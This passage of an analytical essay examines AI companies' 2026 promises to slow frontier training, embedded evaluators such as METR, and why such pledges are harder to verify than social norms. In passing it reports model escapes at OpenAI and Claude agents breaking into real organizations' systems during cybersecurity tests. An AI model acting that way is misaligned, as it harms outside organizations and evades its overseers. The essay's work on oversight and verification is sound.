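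The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. These meetings may be the most useful part of the agreement, because the companies can question each other about what their promises mean. Separately, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body for early 2027.

### Evaluators move in

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to them. The six employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR staff working with Anthropic on other projects can't see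 the embedded team's work.

This was the first of the 12 September promises to produce something outsiders could check. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control in negotiations over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more flexible. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish. Mowshowitz praised the original commitment but concluded that it had not fully survived, because companies still have intellectual property to hide. Others doubted that six people were enough. An executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* called the arrangement a pilot and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident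 examiners.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The agreements came about two months after Altman's same-day promise. OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced in August 2025 that they had tested each other's public models, and that both had relaxed some safeguards for the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

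### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed five principles for American law and described what Anthropic was already doing. The company had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready by then. Smaller internal research continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the company had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones.

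Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model to make the next one more capable, though it may use it for safety and security research. This is a small step towards what Howard demanded in June. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic would lose at most about a week of work per model from a 14-day wait. METR reported in November that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, so if the wait took away all such help, Anthropic would do about 7 days' worth of work in 14 days. The real loss would be smaller because its staff can keep using the previous model. By the same reasoning, it would lose up to a month from a 60-day wait. METR's finding is also the clearest evidence about the speed of progress from an outside evaluator,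 and it shows acceleration.

The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice, but investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for announcing it. Its shares rose by about 10% that day, after weeks of weak trading that followed its record stock market debut. Investors may have been reacting to other things in the essay, such as Amodei's account of how quickly Anthropic was building its own software with Claude.

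### Did anyone slow down because a rival did?

No company has shown that it slowed because another one did. The table separates what each company gave up from what outsiders could check.

| Step in 2026 | What the company gave up | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| July statement by employees | Nothing | Who signed |
| OpenAI's pause announced in August | Two weeks of some training; computing power for monitoring | Almost nothing |
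| Endorsements of 12 September | Nothing at the time | Whether evaluators later arrived |
| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October | Eleven days of training its most capable models | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | That the model was not on sale |
| White House accord | Nothing at the time | Whether companies set up the controls |
| METR's access to Anthropic | Some secrecy | METR's published findings |
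| OpenAI's four assessors | Some secrecy | Findings that survive redaction |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Little, unless METR reports on it |

OpenAI's August pause came before Amodei's September essay, and both of OpenAI's training pauses followed escapes by its own models, so it had reasons to stop even if Anthropic had continued at full speed. Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain by an incident, because Amodei said that it was not a response to one and that the company was holding itself to a higher standard. But OpenAI had resumed training weeks earlier, and Amodei presented the delay as a demonstration of his proposed principles. He didn't say Anthropic would speed up if OpenAI did, or ask OpenAI to match the delay.

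In some ways, the delay resembles a step in Osgood's strategy. Anthropic made a visible sacrifice, tied it to a declared policy and left room for more. But it announced the delay only at the end of the month in which pretraining had been due to start, and it addressed its requests mainly to lawmakers rather than to its rivals.

A shared shock explains the September statements quite well. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building AI, and he urged every company to behave as if it had been responsible for the incident. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* also emphasizes the incident, along with a report on attempts to use Claude for research that could help make biological weapons. If all the companies had become more worried at once, they would have endorsed pacing whether or not they expected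 rivals to follow, so their agreement is weak evidence of reciprocity.

The better case for reciprocity concerns openness. Altman adopted the idea of embedded evaluators within hours of Amodei's promise, mentioned Amodei by name, and carried it out. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and those companies then copy it. This would work for evaluators, because they may help a company attract staff and satisfy legislators. It would work less well for a long pause in training, which could make a company lose the race.

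Critics see commercial or political motives. In October 2025, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that favor it over competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark sincere, but quoted another critic who thought their concern made it hypocritical to keep building. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl dismissed the June warnings as part of an industry "hype train." The timing in September also invited suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, the congressional elections were 51 days away, and legislators were demanding action.

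Martin thinks the financial incentives mostly pull the other way. AI stocks fell after the September statements, and Altman postponed OpenAI's own share offering, saying that safety work came first. OpenAI also paused again and Anthropic delayed a model, though no law required either, which was some of what Sacks had dared the companies to do. This makes it unlikely that the whole episode was for show, but the sacrifices lasted only days or weeks, and a company that planned to race later could have made the same ones.

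Some objections would remain even if the companies were sincere. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few powerful companies from one country set limits together under an exemption from antitrust law. Their rules could protect them from smaller competitors even if they believed their warnings. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution thought that the companies would still control outside auditing until they made firm, public commitments.

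Much of the evidence about speed still comes from the companies. Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed which training runs stopped, or whether the company used the idle computing power to advance other models. Altman defined pacing as going more slowly than a company otherwise could. An evaluator checking that would need to know both how fast the company went and how fast it would have gone otherwise.

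### Google, Meta, xAI and China

No other large American developer appears to have announced a comparable delay in training. Hassabis said in January that he would probably advocate a pause if all the others were willing, and his September reply is consistent with that. That condition has not been met. Google has signed the White House accord and is helping to plan the standards body, but neither commits it to slowing down.

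Musk's three-word endorsement was notable because he had refused to join earlier appeals. But his company had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, so the endorsement alone is weak evidence of a slowdown. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry standards. A few senior Meta researchers signed the July statement as individuals, but Meta itself has promised little beyond the accord's controls.

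No Chinese company signed the accord, and Berkowitz found nobody in China who had similarly changed their mind. Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Trump also initially rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins."

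Amodei's plan gives Chinese developers reason to be suspicious. He supports tighter limits on their access to advanced chips and would slow American companies only as much as their lead over China allows, because he fears that Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. A Chinese developer could therefore shorten any American slowdown by catching up, and Amodei promises it no better treatment if it slows down. The American and Chinese governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, through which each side could learn about the other's accidents but not its training plans.

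## Why commitments by AI companies differ from social norms

People in a hurry usually don't jump a queue, even when the others waiting are strangers and nobody official is watching. Queueing resembles restraint in a race because each person would gain by pushing ahead, but everyone would lose if they all did. If strangers can manage this, half a dozen AI companies whose leaders know one another might seem well placed to do the same.

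A social norm, such as queuing, is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who breaks it. A company's promise to train AI more slowly lacks most of the conditions that sustain such norms.

### How a norm holds

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that people prefer to follow a norm only if they expect most others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and expect most others to think they should follow it too, and perhaps to punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). A traveler who queues at home may therefore push onto a bus in a city where everyone pushes, even though the traveler's values haven't changed.

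In a 2009 experiment, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao asked people to divide money with a stranger after telling them what earlier participants had done or what those participants thought was right. When the two messages conflicted, people mostly did what others had done. The executives who endorsed slower AI development in September 2026 told their rivals what they thought was right, but much less about what they themselves would do.

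People in queues do show their disapproval, though not reliably. In a study published in 1986 by the psychologist Stanley Milgram and colleagues, helpers cut into 129 queues in New York. Somebody objected in 54% of queues when one person cut in, and in 91% when two did. When two more helpers stood just behind a single intruder and said nothing, objections fell to about 5%. Enforcement depended heavily on the person directly behind the intruder, who had the most obvious reason to complain.

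Strangers can also enforce cooperation without ever meeting the same person twice. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori modeled a community whose members meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma and know only what has happened to them. Suppose everyone cooperates until a partner cheats them, and then cheats every later partner. The first cheater turns one partner into a cheater, those two can turn two more, and in a community of eight, everyone could be cheating after three rounds. A patient player who foresees this has a reason not to cheat first.

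In a community of 1,000, the collapse would take at least ten rounds, so the threat is weaker. Kandori's result also requires that being cheated hurts a lot, because otherwise a victim might accept the loss rather than spread the damage. He also found that if members carry a visible mark of good or bad standing, the others can punish only the cheat, for a limited time, and keep cooperating among themselves. There are few enough AI companies that retaliation would spread quickly, but they want to avoid a general return to racing, so a public mark of standing would suit them better.

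The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that in arrangements that lasted, some of them for centuries, the members usually did the monitoring themselves or chose monitors who answered to them. They also used graduated sanctions, which start small and grow if the offender persists. In some irrigation systems, farmers took water in turn, and the next farmer waited beside the canal. This kept the farmer ahead from running over time and took almost no extra effort.

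A small first penalty allows for honest mistakes. It also shows offenders that someone is watching and reassures everyone else that they aren't the only ones obeying the rule. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found that they broadly supported Ostrom's conclusions.

### A queue and a training run

| | Queueing | A promise to slow training |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see a breach? | Everyone nearby | Mostly people inside the company |
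| How soon? | At once | After weeks or months, if ever |
| What does one breach gain? | A few minutes | Possibly a lasting lead |
| Can the harm be undone? | Yes, by going to the back | Only in part, and not after a disaster |
| Who punishes, and at what cost? | The next person, with a few words | Rivals, by racing, which endangers them too |
| How clear is the rule? | Nearly everyone knows it | Companies disagree about what counts |

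The norm of queueing can survive weak enforcement because each breach does little harm. Nearly half of the lone intruders in Milgram's queue-jumping experiment met no objection, yet New Yorkers still queue, since losing a minute to an intruder gives them little reason to give up on queues. But an AI company that loses the decisive race to a competitor that broke its commitment may not get another chance to compete.

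A person who jumps a queue can restore the original order by going to the back. A company that exceeds an agreed limit can delete the resulting model, but its researchers will still know which methods worked and could rebuild it more quickly. Deleting the company's copy also won't help if the model has already escaped or caused a catastrophe.

Punishment also does more harm to those who impose it. Telling a queue-jumper to go to the back doesn't slow the queue, but a company that responds to a breach by racing adds to a danger it shares. Its rivals may doubt, perhaps correctly, that it would race over a minor violation. Threats of smaller penalties, agreed in advance, would be more credible. For example, the other companies could first publicize the violation, then demand extra inspections, and resume faster development only if the violation continued.

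A promise to slow AI training is harder to interpret than a social norm such as queueing. When people argue about a queue, for instance because someone is holding a place for a friend, those present can settle the matter in seconds. Slowing training could mean starting runs later, making them smaller, releasing fewer models or using less AI in research. OpenAI and Anthropic both continued smaller-scale work during their pauses in 2026, and whether that respected the spirit of a slowdown depends on which meaning their rivals had in mind.

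### Two invented breaches

When rivals take k rounds to notice a breach, restraint in a repeated dilemma requires δ^k to be at least (T − R)/(T − P). As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose each round is a month and both companies have a discount factor δ of 0.98, so a payoff a year away counts for about 78% of the same payoff now.

| | Skipping a promised safety test | A secret training run |
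|---|---|---|
| Monthly payoff when both keep the promise (R) | 10 | 10 |
| Monthly payoff from cheating unnoticed (T) | 11 | 40 |
| Monthly payoff after the promise collapses (P) | 8 | 8 |
| Time before the rival notices | 1 month | 6 months |
| Required value of δ^k | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Actual value of δ^k | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Does restraint hold? | Yes | No |
| Longest delay it could survive | 54 months | 3 months |

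A company would not benefit overall from skipping a test, even if its rival took more than four years to notice. A secret training run offers a much larger gain, so the rival would have to notice within about three months to deter it. Faster monitoring could therefore deter a secret run by cutting the time to detection from six months to three.

Even quick detection fails to deter cheating if the secret run might produce a permanent lead, a risk that doesn't arise when someone jumps a queue. Suppose the rival notices after one month, but by then there is some chance that the cheat has a permanent lead and will keep earning 40. A chance of just over 4% is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

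### What outsiders can see

Anyone can test a model on the day it is released, but the release date doesn't reliably show when the company built it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei says that Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 and didn't make them generally available until June. Selected partners had access sooner, but a rival that watched only general releases would have learned of the models four months late. In the invented example, a delay that long is enough for restraint to fail.

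Large computing clusters are easier to find, because they need enormous buildings and a lot of power and cooling. Since November 2025, the research group Epoch AI has published estimates of the capacity of large AI data centers, based on satellite images, permits and company announcements. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Whether a company builds new data centers therefore doesn't show whether it is keeping its promise.

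Outsiders rarely see models that a company uses only internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Such models can change how fast a company appears to be progressing. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump. The internal models' scores made that argument untenable.

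Better algorithms are even harder to detect. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company that kept its computing power constant for two years could achieve what would have taken eight times as much at the start. A cap on computing power would loosen over time unless the companies kept lowering it. To do that, they would have to agree on how fast their secret methods were improving.

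AI's contribution to research may be the hardest thing to measure from outside a company. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from this that coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher achieved. But he had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

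### Checking the computing records

Computing records could reveal some of what satellites miss. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a full record of the training. An inspector could later choose some of the fingerprints and check whether the recorded training would have produced them. A developer could still train on chips the inspector didn't know about, so the plan also requires tracking who owns the chips.

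*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), by Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, develops the idea further by considering hardware that could report how much computing power a training run used, how the chips were connected and where they were, without exposing a company's other secrets. The paper grew out of a workshop and mostly identifies open problems. O'Gara and colleagues call for more research before anyone can rely on such systems at scale.

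Perfect records could show that a company had stayed below a limit on computing power or had not begun a large training run before a certain date, but they would be less useful for distinguishing research from ordinary business. Reinforcement learning, for example, consists largely of running a model and scoring its output, which can look much like serving customers. If inspectors checked the records only twice a year, a company that cheated could get a head start of up to six months.

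### What evaluators learned inside Anthropic

Evaluators who work inside a company can see things that satellites and chip records don't show. Amodei called using such evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 gives some idea of how effective inside evaluators might be.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that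 Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review. The three METR researchers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their work or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing. They still formed a less favorable view of Anthropic's monitoring than a rival would have formed from the report's public version.

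METR then had far more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For 11 weeks, it examined training data and the scores of unreleased models, and it interviewed about 15 staff. METR had been able to publish everything it wrote when it had less access. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so METR had to ask readers to trust its judgment.

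Anthropic had a reason for the cuts that supporters of restraint should take seriously. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (statement in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Arms inspections carry a similar risk of revealing information that helps rivals.

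Even METR's investigation might not have shown whether Anthropic had kept a promise to slow down. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate was very uncertain, and METR said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. If Anthropic had promised to slow from twice the old pace to one and a half times, both speeds would have fallen within METR's range.

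According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff estimates that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast came from informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. Evaluators can confirm a particular event, such as the start of a training run, much more easily than they can measure a company's overall speed.

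METR found that what Anthropic told the public differed from what the company knew. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" how much research had accelerated, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A rival that relied on Anthropic's public statements could have missed this.

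Companies can also be slow to discover what has happened in their own systems. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while collecting material for the evaluator METR, staff found a set of records they had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. METR's request helped reveal the incident, but only after seven months, even though nobody had been trying to hide it.

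### Advantages that companies have

AI companies have some advantages over strangers in a queue. There are only a few leading developers, they deal with one another constantly, and their reputations last from year to year. METR has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator trusted by all five could give them the same information about who was keeping an agreement, much like the mark of standing in Kandori's model. But this group does not include xAI or the Chinese developers, and one fast rival outside it could be enough to upset the agreement.

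Employees are another source of information, since they move between companies, have friends at rival firms and sometimes resign in protest. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and said publicly that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. Someone planning a secret training run would have to worry that one of the many people involved would also speak out. But employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, and many own shares that would gain value if their company won the race.

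Journalists can spread news of a breach within hours, and unlike rivals, they can punish it without racing. They are good at noticing breaches such as a missing report, but are less likely to notice a training run that a company has kept quiet unless somebody tells them.

The law can also penalize AI companies for breaking some promises, whereas it almost never penalizes people for jumping a queue. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. But a developer can change its framework, and could therefore legally drop a promise to slow down, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

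Other forms of liability apply only after harm has occurred. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko argues that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim of hacking by AI agents filed a criminal complaint. Such liability gives companies a reason to control their models, but no direct reason to develop them slowly. It also offers no remedy for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to sue.

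### When competitors agree to hold back

Ostrom found that lasting communities usually had governments that let them make their own rules. Competing companies don't have that freedom. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without weighing the reasons for it. Executives can go to prison for serious violations, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

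A safety motive may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that anyone who thinks competition is harmful should take that argument to Congress. European law also protects competition over technical progress. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

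Antitrust law generally allows companies to hold back at the same time if each decides to do so independently. Separate public promises are therefore legally safer than a pact, but a conditional promise can come close to an offer to make one. In 2004, the head of Valassis, an American company that printed advertising inserts, told investors on a conference call how it would stop a price war if its only major rival cooperated, and said it would otherwise resume the war. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006.

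An AI company that publicly offered to pause on stated terms if its rivals did the same would be making a similar statement. Its lawyers could argue that slowing a dangerous technology is different from raising the price of advertising, and they might win. But making a promise precise, conditional and public also makes it look more like an agreement, even though it helps rivals understand the promise. Joint punishment is risky too, since competitors that agree to stop dealing with a rival may be organizing an illegal boycott.

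Companies can still cooperate in some ways despite these obstacles. American companies can jointly ask the government to impose a limit, and they can usually develop common safety tests more easily than they can agree on how fast to advance. Amodei wrote that some of the most helpful coordination on pacing was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could grant an exemption, ideally limited to specified safety measures so that the companies couldn't use it to protect their profits.

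### From publishing tests to giving up a lead

A promise to publish safety tests with every major release works most like a norm. Anyone can check whether a report came with the release, and the company gains little by leaving it out. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, journalists and researchers soon noticed. Google published a short one in April, which critics found thin, and in August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its promise. Like Ostrom's sanctions, the criticism took little effort and grew over time. It probably helped produce the report, but outsiders still had little way to judge how careful the tests had been.

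Letting evaluators into a company comes fairly close to working like a social norm. If the company shuts them out, they can say so publicly, and everyone understands what their departure would mean. But a company can restrict what evaluators see more easily than it can shut them out without attracting attention. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access, so it may have to weigh a public complaint against the chance of being allowed back.

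A promise to delay one large training run until a named date is somewhat like a social norm. An evaluator can check whether the company kept it, and a delay of a few weeks may not decide the race. A promise to advance at half speed is much less like a norm, even if the sacrifice is similar, because nobody can say exactly what full speed would have been.

A promise to give up a decisive lead is very unlike a social norm such as queueing, because a single breach could decide who wins the race. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by keeping Mythos off general sale for four months. That was a commercial sacrifice, but Anthropic had already built the model and could still use it for its own research. Giving up a decisive lead would have meant not building the model, even though a rival might be building one.
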